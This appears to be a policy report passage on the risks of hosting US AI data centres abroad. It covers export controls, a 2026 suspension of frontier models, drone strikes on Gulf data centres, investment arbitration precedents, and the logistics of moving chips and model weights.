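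The list includes eight American companies and two Emirati ones, G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42. The Emirati companies must become American by 6 April 2027 or apply to BIS to keep their approval. The rule doesn't explain what becoming American involves, which might be registering in an American state or selling a majority stake. Export control specialists told EnterpriseAM that they had never seen such a condition (*Will G42 become a US company?*, 2026). The article suggests that Washington may want a way out in case technology reaches China, something to trade for the UAE's promised $1.4 trillion of investment in the United States, or a share of G42.

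BIS issued the rule without asking for public comment, because American law exempts export controls from that procedure. It could presumably revoke the rule just as quickly.

Saudi Arabia's access to American chips is less secure than the UAE's. In 2025 the United States approved Saudi Arabia's Humain and the UAE's G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. Since then the UAE has received a standing legal status, while Saudi Arabia still relies on a licence that Washington can revoke for a particular product or user. June Park, a political economist interviewed by EnterpriseAM, thinks the UAE's closer defence ties and the American export control officer stationed there help explain the difference.

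A host that seized a cluster would also have trouble getting anyone to maintain it. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) describes General Prohibition 10, which forbids people to use, store, finance or service controlled equipment if they know of an export violation connected with it. Knowing includes being aware of a high probability of a violation. Transferring the chips to a new owner would normally require a licence, so a foreign engineer who repaired them after a seizure would risk American penalties.

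The UAE may have a loophole, since its government agencies can now receive advanced chips without a licence. A ministry that took over a cluster for its own use could argue that it had broken no American export rule. The US government would probably close the loophole within days, and it would have many other ways to respond.

### The June 2026 directive

Refusing a host new chips hurts it slowly, because the old ones keep working. The United States can cut off access to models much faster. The order that led Anthropic to switch off its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models reached the company at 5:21 pm on 12 June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, and the company complied within hours.

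The order was an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS immediately impose a licence requirement on a single company. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. No other agency reviewed this letter. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a congressional hearing that the law did not require such a review (S&P Global, 2026).

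The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that stop Fable from helping with cyberattacks. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the technique could turn the model into a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique had uncovered only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic's account is more detailed, but the government had not published its evidence.

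The legal basis was also doubtful. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security had also said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. In January the House had passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if they already covered it. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued to have the order cancelled.

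On 26 June the department let some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the whole requirement on 30 June, after 18 days, in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). By then Anthropic had added more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

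The directive did not concern data centres abroad, but a host considering expelling an American operator would have to assume that it might lose access to American models the same evening. That loss would affect its banks, hospitals and software companies long before a shortage of new chips did.

Using this power can harm the host's own interests. The think tank CEPA argues that the shutdown hurt people defending against cyberattacks, angered Europeans and helped Chinese competitors. French President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) compares the situation with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built Galileo, China built BeiDou and Russia revived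 GLONASS, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars.

If frontier AI follows the same course, each shutdown will make the next one less effective, because hosts will find other suppliers and C in the calculation above will shrink. But Europe took many years to build a satellite system, and almost no government can train frontier models at the leaders' pace, so the threat should remain serious for some time.

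### Protection, and the threat to leave

The United States can also offer or withhold military protection. It made the UAE a Major Defense Partner in September 2024, a status that only India shares. The July chip rule mentions the UAE's help in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. Nobody outside the two governments seems to know how closely they have linked chips, investment and defence. An explicit threat to withdraw protection would be awkward for Washington because it wants to keep its bases in the UAE. EnterpriseAM reports that the war has made those bases more important.

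The home state might even end an arrangement that the host wants to keep. On 20 November 2026 President Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres in other countries. He mentioned a proposed site in Finland and said his administration would not allow it (Mollman 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). He gave no details and said he had not yet told his own officials.

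The administration may never impose the tax. If it did, hosts would lose income through no fault of their own, and American operators might stop replacing their chips. David Bach, president of the Swiss business school IMD, told The National that American unpredictability is both a risk and an opportunity for the Gulf, because companies are looking for more stable places to put their digital services. The Gulf's state-owned firms could take some of that business, though they would still need American chips.

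### Pressure from voters and power bills

At home, a host government is most likely to face complaints about electricity. A 1 GW campus running at full load uses 8.76 terawatt-hours a year. The Associated Press' *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* describes how anger over data centres and rising power prices in the United States helped elect Democrats who had promised to restrict the centres. Voters elsewhere could be even less patient with a foreign company that mostly serves foreign customers. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

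If a shortage pushed the price of power to $300 per megawatt-hour, the campus would be using electricity worth $2.6 billion a year, well above the $1 billion the host was earning from it. But the host could get most of that back by rationing the site's power until the shortage passed, without ending the agreement or losing the chips it hoped to buy later. The politics of electricity will probably lead to far more curtailment than eviction, as in Ireland.

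Water is a similar problem in dry countries. Strataphy, a Saudi company, uses the ground's thermal properties to cool buildings with less electricity and no water. It told The National that it expects data centres to make up more than 85 percent of its clients by the end of 2027, up from none at the end of 2025. Most of its data centre customers are government-owned, so Gulf states seem to be taking the problem seriously before it becomes political.

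A change of government can matter more than any of this. New rulers who need a quick success, or who expect to lose office soon, care less about income in later years. If r is 30 percent instead of 10, the total cost for the host that needs new chips falls from $26.6 billion to $10.7 billion, slightly below its gain of $10.8 billion. It is a coincidence that these two figures are so close, but withdrawal is always more attractive to a more impatient government, because most of the costs come later. This is consistent with the history of military bases, in which Libya and Niger expelled American forces soon after coups.

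Hosts also have to consider changes of government in Washington. An Abu Dhabi company, Aryam Investment 1, bought 49 percent of the Trump family's cryptocurrency venture, World Liberty Financial, in a $500 million deal. Democratic lawmakers have asked whether this influenced the approval of chips for the UAE and said they would investigate if they won Congress. They take control in January 2027. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told EnterpriseAM that he does not expect a full reversal, because American cloud companies and the Gulf are now tied to each other.

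### Choosing between the United States and China

The November 2026 rule makes it harder for a host to do business with both countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it wants to stop companies from getting round the chip controls by renting computers in third countries. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives companies based in China, or in another country under an American arms embargo, access to more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips provide. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

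Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences for advanced chips, whoever the customers are. Chips for American companies are exempt if the companies file monthly reports. A Malaysian government will therefore find it easier to host an American operator than to equip a local one, which gives it good reason to keep the Americans but also to resent them. According to The Vanguard USA, the Commerce Department has said it could restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion.

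Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the rule confirms the licence requirement for the UAE, except in deals involving only approved entities. The UAE has already made substantial concessions to get that approval. G42 has divested from Huawei, although two of Abu Dhabi's sovereign funds, ADIA and Mubadala, still invest in China. Saudi Arabia has kept more alternatives, including Huawei, which has run a cloud service there since 2023.

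China is a more credible alternative source of models than of chips. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that anyone with enough hardware can download and run. British and American government testers tried it on a simulated attack against a company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times in ten. Despite this gap, a host could run such a model on captured chips without anyone's permission. However, China might stop releasing its best models, for instance if attackers used them against Chinese interests.

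### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

Hosting foreign compute can also make a country a target. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and another drone landed near a third, in Bahrain, and damaged it. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) reports that the strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and that water used to fight the fires caused more damage. Amazon divides its UAE region into three zones so that the region can keep running if one fails, but the attack disabled two at once. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* cites the Uptime Institute's view that this was the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider.

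Small Wars Journal says the strikes disrupted banking, payments and ride-hailing across the Gulf for more than 24 hours. Amazon told customers to move their work to other regions, but for some it was too late. In September the company said it could not restore data held only in one of the UAE zones.

Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked the Bahrain site because it helped supply intelligence to the American military. A host may not know whether a site on its own land does the same. *Iran threat puts Stargate UAE data centre in focus* (Tarre, 2026) reports that a Revolutionary Guards general, Ebrahim Zolfaghari, threatened Stargate UAE in a video on 3 April, the first time Iran had named it as a potential target. He made the threat conditional on the United States bombing Iranian power plants, so the safety of a site in Abu Dhabi depended partly on an American decision.

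An agreement with the host cannot remove this danger. Brookings points out that reinforced buildings, jamming and air defences are expensive and may still fail against a sustained swarm of cheap drones. If a data centre attracts missiles, the host government might reasonably let the lease expire, as Saudi Arabia did with the American base at Dhahran.

No Gulf host appears to have done so. The UAE revised its plans but kept building. EnterpriseAM cites industry figures of about 1 GW of data centre capacity in the Middle East, with another 2.2 GW under construction and 12 GW planned. Washington then rewarded the UAE's help in the war with easier access to chips. The war seems to have tied the UAE more closely to the United States, at least so far, because the UAE needs American air defences as well as American chips. A host that had no quarrel with Iran before the Americans arrived might instead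 have distanced itself from the United States.

### Who depends on whom?

Brookings warns that if much of the American AI industry comes to rely on foreign sites, the hosts could gain "structural leverage" over American decisions and use it in a diplomatic dispute. It cautiously compares this with the world's reliance on Taiwan for advanced chips, and adds that the United States might have to promise more military protection to keep the sites safe. The paper does not estimate how likely any of this is.

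Woodward and Rogoyski instead see host states as dependent on the countries that produce frontier AI. They cite an estimate that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power behind it, and describe everyone else's access to the best models as a privilege that the producing state can revoke within days. They use the term "chokepoint effect" from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who studied how states at the centre of a network can cut others off from it.

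The UAE has some leverage besides the sites. G42's investors include Microsoft and the American private equity firm Silver Lake, both of which have influence in Washington and would lose money if the chips stopped. Emirati investors have also put money into OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, at a time when AI is holding up the American stock market. These stakes may bring less control than it might seem. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, its documents listed no Gulf investor holding 5 percent or more.

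How much damage each side can do depends on how long the dispute lasts. A host can cut the power to a campus in a day, and the operator immediately loses its computing. A ban on new chips takes years to hurt the host, because its existing chips keep running. The United States can respond quickly by shutting off models, but doing so as clumsily as it did in June would anger the host's neighbours. In a dispute lasting a few weeks, the host of a large training site could therefore do more damage than Brookings' critics allow. Over several years, the supplier of chips and models has the advantage, and a host that expects to need both will usually consider that before starting a dispute.

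For now the Americans have little at stake in any one foreign country. A developer could lose the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE without giving up its next model. Brookings' warning would be much more serious if a developer put, say, a third of its training capacity in one host country and had no spare capacity at home.

The April 2027 deadline for G42 and Core42 will be an early test of whether the United States keeps its side of the bargain. G42 has divested from Huawei, and the UAE has supported the United States in a war and promised enormous investments. If BIS renews the companies' access, the UAE will have good reason to keep cooperating. If it refuses, other hosts will notice that doing what Washington asked was not enough to keep access to chips.

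## What can an investor recover when consent is withdrawn?

In the example of the $30 billion campus, a host with another source of chips would gain by taking the site only if it paid less than about an eighth of the site's value in compensation. Whether it would have to pay that much depends largely on whether the investor can bring a claim outside the host's courts. Investment treaties often let a company take a foreign government to arbitration without waiting for its own government to act. Quinn Emanuel cites a United Nations count of at least 2,608 investment agreements in force, but the United States has no such treaty with several of the countries now building AI campuses.

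### Does a treaty cover the investment?

The United States does not seem to have an investment treaty in force with the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India or the Philippines. But a 2001 treaty protects American investors in Bahrain, and the American free trade agreement with Singapore also lets investors go to arbitration. So Amazon could probably bring a treaty claim over its data centres in Bahrain but not over those in the UAE.

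Without a treaty, an American operator in the Gulf has to rely on local law and its contracts. The UAE and Saudi Arabia both promise compensation for property the state takes, but local courts would normally decide the amount. An arbitration clause helps only against whoever signed the contract, which may not include the ministry that issues permits.

Many companies get round the lack of a treaty by investing through a third country. Britain has an investment treaty with the UAE and Germany has one with Saudi Arabia, so an American company could own a Gulf project through a British or German subsidiary. Quinn Emanuel says a genuine structure can qualify for protection even if the treaty influenced the choice of country, provided the company sets it up before a dispute is foreseeable. Philip Morris moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong company after Australia announced plain packaging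 for cigarettes, and in 2015 a tribunal rejected its claim as an abuse. Some treaties also let the host deny protection to a subsidiary that does no real business in the country where it is registered.

Routing an investment through a foreign subsidiary works less well in India, which began ending most of its older investment treaties in 2016. Its 2024 treaty with the UAE requires investors to spend three years pursuing a remedy in India before they can go to arbitration. Routing also works badly inside the European Union, whose courts reject arbitration between an investor from one member state and the government of another. Nebius, which is based in the Netherlands, therefore probably has no usable treaty claim against Finland over its site in Lappeenranta. A subsidiary also gives an operator no protection against its own government. An American operator's British subsidiary could sue the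 UAE for closing a site, but its treaty would not help if Washington blocked the chip shipments.

The tribunal must also decide whether the claimant made a covered investment. Treaties commonly protect shares, land, leases, permits and long-term contracts, and some protect loans. The tribunal must assess each company in the chain separately, because a bank is not covered just because its borrower is. Nebius would own its chips at Oxagon, which is a fairly ordinary investment. Humain's unnamed American customer may own nothing in Saudi Arabia except a right to use rented computing, and some treaties exclude purely commercial contracts.

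### Revoking a permit

An investor with a suitable treaty usually alleges expropriation, a denial of "fair and equitable treatment", or both. Expropriation can be direct, when the state takes the property, or indirect, when the owner keeps it but loses substantially all its value. Fair and equitable treatment is broader, and generally protects investors against arbitrary conduct and, in many cases, against the state breaking specific promises they relied on.

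Bear Creek, a Canadian company, planned a silver mine at Santa Ana in southern Peru. Because the company was foreign and the site was close to the border, it needed a decree declaring the project a public necessity, which it got in 2007. Protesters looted and burned its camp the following year. In 2011 opponents from Aymara communities blocked an international highway and the bridge to Bolivia, and in June the government revoked the decree.

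In *Bear Creek Mining Corporation v. Republic of Perú* (2017), a tribunal at ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment disputes, found that Peru's revocation of the decree was an unlawful indirect expropriation. Peru argued that the company had obtained the decree illegally and that the unrest justified revoking it, but the tribunal rejected both arguments. Officials had known about and supported the company's work with local communities, so they could not later call that work inadequate. The tribunal said the government had "panicked" and had not given the company a hearing.

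One arbitrator, Philippe Sands, agreed that Peru was liable but would have halved the damages. Bear Creek had consulted, and offered jobs to, only some of the affected communities, and Sands thought the company was as responsible for the unrest as the government. Sands wrote that the treaty was not an insurance policy for an investor that had failed to win local acceptance. The majority rejected this view, but a future tribunal might adopt it. That possibility probably matters to the developers at New Clark City, where consultations with local communities were still incomplete in August.

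### When a pause becomes a breach

A moratorium on new projects is more common than an outright revocation. The leading example is *Windstream Energy LLC v. Government of Canada* (Permanent Court of Arbitration, 2016). In August 2010 the American company Windstream signed a contract to sell electricity from a planned 300-megawatt wind farm in Lake Ontario. The following February, Ontario stopped all offshore wind development, citing gaps in the science. Officials told Windstream that its project was on hold, not cancelled.

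The tribunal found no expropriation, because the contract was still in force and Windstream still had its CAD 6 million security deposit. It also accepted the moratorium itself. Electricity prices and a coming election had influenced the decision to impose it, but the scientific concern was at least partly genuine.

Canada lost because of what Ontario did afterwards. The province carried out little of the promised research and gave its power authority no instructions for renegotiating the contract. It neither revived the project nor formally ended it. The tribunal held that leaving the company in this "legal and contractual limbo" was unfair and inequitable.

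By this reasoning, Singapore's pause on new data centres and Ireland's limits on grid connections would probably not breach a treaty with similar wording. A host would be more likely to breach one if it told a foreign operator for years that its partly approved campus could still go ahead, but did nothing to let it proceed.

The power authority's successor terminated Windstream's contract in February 2020, and the company brought a second case for up to CAD 333 million. In the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Windstream Energy LLC USA v The Government of Canada* (2026), the tribunal found neither an expropriation nor any new breach, and awarded nothing. Windstream could bring that case only under transitional rules for older investments. The agreement that replaced NAFTA in 2020 has no investor arbitration for Americans in Canada, so an American company building a data centre there today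 could not bring a similar case.

### Specific promises and general laws

A 2007 Spanish decree offered renewable energy producers a fixed price for the working life of their plants. Spain could not afford this after the financial crisis, and between 2010 and 2014 it replaced the scheme with much less generous payments. Investors brought more than fifty cases under the Energy Charter Treaty, claiming over $10 billion in total.

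Quinn Emanuel, which has an interest in such claims, reports that Spain tended to win when investors had relied only on a general law. Investors with individual assurances did better, and the firm cites awards of €101 million and €300 million. The type of assurance doesn't fully explain the results, however. In *Charanne*, which Spain won, the tribunal considered only the first cuts. In *Isolux*, which Spain also won, the company had invested in 2012, when further cuts were easier to foresee. Italy promised solar producers twenty years of payments through individual contracts and then cut those payments by 17 to 25 percent. At least six tribunals have ruled on the merits of claims over the Italian cuts, some in favor of the investors and others in favor of Italy.

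Still, a specific promise improves an investor's chances. General rules are hard to challenge. In July 2026, for example, a tribunal rejected wind investors' €353 million claim over new German regulations (Mealey's *Tribunal Dismisses Wind Power Investors' 353M Euro Claim Against Germany* (2026)). If Saudi Arabia enacts its draft hub law, a customer who relies only on the statute will probably have a weaker claim than an operator whose site the government has named in a written agreement.

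### What can the state say in its defence?

A state that expropriates an investment usually has to pay for it, even if it acts for a good public purpose. Most treaties make public purpose one of the conditions of a lawful expropriation, together with fair procedure, no discrimination and compensation. A state that wants to pay nothing has to show that it was regulating, not expropriating. Tribunals often accept this when a measure is genuine, proportionate and applies to everyone. An order that closes one foreign data centre would be much harder to defend than a rule that rations power for all data centres.

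Many newer treaties have exceptions for health, public order or essential security. Some security exceptions let the state judge for itself what its security requires, which leaves a tribunal little to review beyond good faith, while others let the tribunal decide. Huawei brought a case against Sweden in January 2022 after the country excluded its equipment from the Swedish 5G network on security grounds. The case, which Quinn Emanuel still listed as pending in 2026, may clarify how far a state can rely on security against a foreign technology company.

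A state can also plead necessity, as Hungary did over the Danube dams. In the Bear Creek case, Sands thought that the treaty's own list of exceptions did not rule out this defence, but that Peru could not meet the test because it could have suspended the decree instead of revoking it. Hosts of data centres would often face the same objection, since a government worried about what a model is doing can usually order the operator to stop running it without seizing the building.

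### How much do tribunals award?

| Dispute | What the state did | Claimed | Awarded or agreed | Share | Years from measure to outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bear Creek v. Peru | Revoked the decree for an unbuilt mine | At least $522.2 million | $18.2 million, plus interest and costs | 3% | 6 |
| Windstream v. Canada, first case | Halted an unbuilt wind farm | CAD 568.5 million | CAD 25.2 million, plus costs | 4% | 6 |
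| Windstream v. Canada, second case | Let the contract end | Up to CAD 333 million | Nothing | 0% | 6 |
| Vattenfall v. Germany | Ordered two nuclear plants to close early | €4.3 billion | €1.425 billion settlement | 33% | 10 |

The Bear Creek figure is from the case summary *Bear Creek Mining Corporation v. Republic of Peru*, and the first Windstream figure is from UNCTAD's *Windstream Energy v. Canada (I)*. Claimants have an incentive to ask for too much, so a low share does not prove that a tribunal was ungenerous. But the investors in the two unbuilt projects recovered a much smaller share of their claims than Vattenfall did for its power stations, for reasons given in the awards.

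Bear Creek's experts valued Santa Ana at $224.2 million by forecasting the mine's profits and discounting them to their 2011 value, a method called discounted cash flow. The tribunal rejected this method because the mine had no record of earnings, lacked many of its permits and faced strong local opposition. It awarded only what the company had spent since 2007, for a total of about $30.4 million with interest and costs, according to Bear Creek Mining (2017). It awarded nothing for the $170.6 million in value that the company said its other Peruvian mine had lost.

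The first Windstream tribunal also rejected the forecasts. It looked at what buyers had paid for early-stage wind projects in Europe and valued the project at €0.07 million per megawatt, or €21 million in total. It converted this to CAD 31.2 million and subtracted the CAD 6 million deposit, which Windstream still had.

A developer that loses its permit before construction should expect to recover roughly its costs, but not its projected profits. A campus that has run for two years with customers under long contracts has a much better argument for future profits. Even then, the tribunal would have to guess what computing will sell for in five years, and the host state's experts would point out how quickly the price has been falling.

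### Getting paid

Most states eventually pay. Quinn Emanuel cites an ICSID study of awards through 2021, which found that states paid voluntarily or settled in about 90 percent of damages cases with a known outcome. Canada missed its 30-day payment deadline in the first Windstream case, and the company went to court in Ontario to enforce the award (Windstream Energy (2017)). Windstream received the full amount, funded by the province, on 15 March 2017, according to Global Affairs Canada's *NAFTA*.

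Spain has been far slower to pay. Its unpaid awards rose from eight to fifteen in a single year, leaving at least $1.3 billion outstanding. Because EU courts have been hostile, its creditors have gone to courts in Britain, Australia and the United States. Even a win may not be final. A committee annulled a €128 million award against Spain because an arbitrator appeared biased, and more than five years later a new tribunal awarded the same investors €262 million (Mealey's, *Split Tribunal Says Spain Owes Investors 262M Euros After Resubmission*, 2025). In 2025 a tribunal awarded an American investor in Argentine power plants more than $730 million on a claim that was 23 years old (Law360, *Tribunal Awards $730M To Investor, Rejects Argentina's Economic Crisis Defense*, 2025).

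ICSID awards are easier to enforce than most, because courts in member countries may not review whether the tribunal was right. But creditors can normally seize only property that the state uses commercially, so they usually cannot take embassies or military equipment. The UAE and Saudi Arabia have plenty of commercial investments abroad, but separate state-owned companies hold much of this wealth, and courts do not readily let a government's creditors take those companies' property.

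The threat of a slow award can still deter a host. Suppose the host takes a campus worth $21.6 billion, a tribunal awards the full value with 5 percent interest, and the host pays after eight years. At a 10 percent discount rate, that costs the host about $14.9 billion in today's money. The host with another source of chips stood to gain $2.7 billion, so an 18 percent chance of such an award would cancel that gain. If the host expected to pay only 4 percent of the value, as Canada did on Windstream's claim, even certain defeat would cost it only about $0.6 billion, too little to deter it.

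### Honduras and its special zones

Honduras created zones called ZEDEs, with their own regulations and administration, under a 2013 law. The best known is Próspera, a development on the island of Roatán run by an American company. Its chief executive, Erick Brimen, says about 600 businesses registered there at its peak and employed around 3,500 people.

Congress repealed the zones' legal basis in 2022, and in September 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously declared it unconstitutional. The judges also voted eight to seven to apply the ruling from the zones' creation, according to El Heraldo's *La PGR espera que Próspera busque conciliación con el Estado de Honduras*, so in law the zones had never validly existed.

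Próspera relies on two guaranteed minimum periods. The ZEDE law provided for a transition of at least ten years if Honduras abolished the zones. Brimen also cites a treaty with Kuwait that guarantees the regime for at least 50 years, and says the treaty protects American investors through their own trade agreement with Honduras. Presumably the argument is that Honduras must treat Americans as well as it treats Kuwaitis.

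The constitutional lawyer Juan Carlos Barrientos accepts that there are grounds for a claim, but notes that Honduras took nobody's property and that Próspera will have to prove how much it lost. El Heraldo's *Zede en Honduras* (2026) reported at the end of October that businesses there still operate, but without the legal regime that attracted them. This is milder than eviction, but it may hurt a company nearly as much if it chose the site mainly for the special rules.

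The company first claimed more than $10.7 billion and has since reduced its claim to about $1.63 billion. Honduras left ICSID in August 2024, which did not affect pending cases, according to La Prensa's *Nasry Asfura anuncia que Honduras se reincorporará al CIADI*. A new government rejoined on 16 August 2026 to reassure investors. An arbitration expert quoted in El Heraldo's *Honduras regresa al Ciadi el 16 de agosto tras casi dos años* (2026) expects the award in 2028, six years after the repeal.

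The two sides may settle first. In September Próspera proposed talks to establish which rules now apply to its investment and then to seek a friendly settlement. The attorney general replied that the government was willing to listen but had to enforce the court's ruling.

### Panama and the canal ports

Panama moved much faster. CK Hutchison, a Hong Kong conglomerate, had run the ports of Balboa and Cristóbal, at opposite ends of the canal, since 1997. Panama renewed the concession in 2021 for another 25 years and owned 10 percent of the operating company, according to The Business Times' *Li Ka-Shing’s port unit starts arbitration against Panama* (2026). President Trump had been pressing Panama over the ports' Chinese links.

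On 29 January 2026 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that both the law behind the concession and the concession's extension were unconstitutional, because they gave the company exclusive privileges and tax exemptions. The ruling took effect on 23 February. President José Raúl Mulino ordered the temporary occupation of the terminals, and subsidiaries of the shipping companies Maersk and MSC took over under concessions of up to 18 months.

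CK Hutchison says the government took property, equipment, technology, employees and protected materials, according to Xinhua's *CK Hutchison seeks damages of over 1.5 bln USD from Panama* (2026). Panama's 10 percent stake in the company did not deter the government, but a host that had paid for half of the chips would have more to lose.

CK Hutchison's subsidiary began arbitration under the concession contract on 3 February and was seeking at least $2 billion by March. The parent company notified Panama of a treaty dispute on 4 February and started a separate case for more than $1.5 billion on 20 August, according to PortNews' *CK Hutchison launches separate $1.5bn-plus arbitration over Panama Canal ports* (2026). Treaties often require about six months between notice and arbitration so that the parties can negotiate. CK Hutchison says it got one "perfunctory" meeting and no offer of compensation.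 It is also pursuing Maersk and MSC, so a company that agrees to run a seized data centre should expect to face claims too.

China put pressure on Panama too. It asked state companies to halt talks on new projects there and has reportedly stepped up inspections of Panamanian-flagged ships in its ports, according to The Maritime Executive's *CK Hutchison Ups the Ante Starting Second $1.5B Arbitration Against Panama* (2026). CK Hutchison had not regained the ports by August, and neither arbitration appears to have produced an award since. A settlement is quite possible, but Panama plans to put the terminals out to tender again, so CK Hutchison will probably recover money rather than its concession.

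### Stabilisation clauses

In a stabilisation clause, a host state promises either to exempt a project from later changes in law or to compensate the investor for them. The older "freezing" kind keeps the law as it stood when the parties signed. Governments now more readily accept a clause that lets the law change but requires them to restore the investor's financial position, perhaps through lower taxes or a longer lease. For a data centre, the clause would need to cover grid charges, curtailment, data rules and ownership limits as well as tax.

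A stabilisation clause is useful evidence in a treaty case and may support a contract claim where there is no treaty, but it doesn't necessarily prevent a takeover. Kuwait ended the concession of the American oil company Aminoil in 1977 although the contract had a stabilisation clause. In 1982 arbitrators held that the clause did not forbid nationalisation with compensation, because such a serious limit on the state would have to be explicit. They awarded Aminoil about $180 million.

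The rulings in Honduras and Panama also show that an agreement's promise of stability may be void if a court decides that the law authorising the agreement was unconstitutional from the start. An investor might still win a treaty claim abroad, because a state cannot normally use its domestic law to excuse a breach of a treaty. But an operator whose only protection is a contract under local law could recover nothing. So for New Clark City, the unresolved question of which Philippine statute covers the land may matter more than the length of the lease.

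### Political risk insurance

Insurance can compensate an investor much sooner than arbitration. Policies typically cover expropriation, political violence and restrictions on taking money out of the country, and some also pay if a host ignores an arbitration award. Investors can buy cover from private insurers, the World Bank's Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency, or government bodies such as the US International Development Finance Corporation. Once a government insurer has paid, it usually takes over the investor's claim. The host then owes money to a foreign state instead of a company, and that prospect can discourage it from acting at all.

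Insurance cover has limits that matter for AI compute. The American agency has traditionally supported projects in poorer countries, so an operator in the Gulf may have to rely mostly on private insurers, who would struggle to cover a $30 billion campus in full. Policies usually have a waiting period and exclude ordinary regulation that applies to everyone, so an operator might never be paid if the host gradually restricted its permits or power. Standard expropriation policies cover only the host's actions, so an operator worried about American export licences would have to buy separate cover.

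### Access, time and control of the site

Arbitrators in investment cases normally award money and rarely order a state to reopen a site. By the time they decide, someone else may have been running it for years. CK Hutchison had 25 days between the ruling and the takeover. Windstream waited six years for its payment, longer than the useful life of most AI chips.

Money is a fairly good substitute for a port company's lost terminal, because the company can use it to buy into another one. But an AI developer in the middle of a training run needs the chips that month. If it has to wait a year or two for another gigawatt of power, its competitors will have released better models by then, and its customers may have moved elsewhere. A tribunal is unlikely to award damages for a model the developer never trained.

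A state that takes control of a site can also gain access to the information held there. CK Hutchison says that Panama took its technology and protected documents along with the cranes. A tribunal can award compensation for such material, but it cannot undo the disclosure. An operator facing that risk benefits more from spare capacity in another country and a way to secure its data within hours than from a strong legal claim that pays out in the 2030s.

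## What happens to the chips and model weights if the host says leave?

An operator can send a model's weights abroad in minutes, but moving the chips takes months, and the building and its power supply have to stay. Most developers presumably keep a copy of their weights in another country, so a sudden eviction is unlikely to destroy a finished model. The greater danger is that the host will read the copy left on the site.

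### What can leave over the network

A model with 2 trillion parameters (the learned numbers that make up the weights), stored at 2 bytes each, would take up 4 terabytes, or 32 trillion bits. A link that carries 100 gigabits per second could transfer the file in 320 seconds. The file would also fit on a pocket-sized drive, which an engineer leaving in a hurry or a thief could easily carry out.

To resume training a half-trained model, the developer needs a full checkpoint, which usually includes the weights, a more precise copy of them, and two running averages for each weight. With a common training method, this comes to about 14 bytes per parameter.

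| | Size | Time at 100 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Finished weights | 4 terabytes | 5 minutes 20 seconds |
| Full training checkpoint | 28 terabytes | 37 minutes |
| Training text (assumed: 30 trillion word fragments at 4 bytes each) | 120 terabytes | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| Customers' files (assumed) | 10,000 terabytes | 9 days |

A developer that copies a checkpoint abroad every six hours would lose only a few hours of training progress in an overnight seizure. Its customers could lose much more, as some Amazon customers did in the UAE.

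Strong protection against theft can slow evacuation. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a draft standard for guarding models against the most capable states. Its *Security Architecture Overview* puts every machine that handles the weights in a sealed part of the network and physically limits how fast data can leave. If the limit were 10 megabits per second, the 4-terabyte file would take 37 days to transfer. Larger transfers have to go on encrypted drives, and in a dispute someone would have to get the drives past the host's customs officers.

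### Moving the chips

Moving 50,000 chips, about a sixth of what a one-gigawatt campus might hold, would take about four months. Nvidia's large systems put 72 chips in a rack weighing about 1.4 tonnes, so the load is roughly 700 racks and nearly 1,000 tonnes. If a crew can disconnect and pack 20 racks a day, packing takes five weeks. Shipping would take about two weeks, reinstalling the racks at the same pace another five, and testing the network and replacing whatever broke on the way five more.

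These estimates are guesses, and a bigger crew would be faster. But the estimates assume that another building with enough power and cooling is available. If it isn't, the operator may have to wait years for a grid connection. The host's customs service also has to let the racks leave the country, and a new destination may require a new export licence.

Brookings notes that smugglers can carry standalone chips such as Nvidia's H100, while the Cerebras WSE-3 is much harder to steal. An owner who had to remove hardware quickly would also find standalone chips easier to move.

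How long an eviction delays training depends on what computing capacity the developer has elsewhere. Suppose it was halfway through a 90-day run on all 50,000 chips. With no spare capacity, it would finish 165 days after the eviction instead of 45. If it could rent 10,000 chips, finishing the run on those alone would take 225 days, which is longer than waiting for the move. Using the rented chips during the move and the whole cluster afterwards would take about 140 days, still about three months longer than without the eviction.

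### Keys and disks

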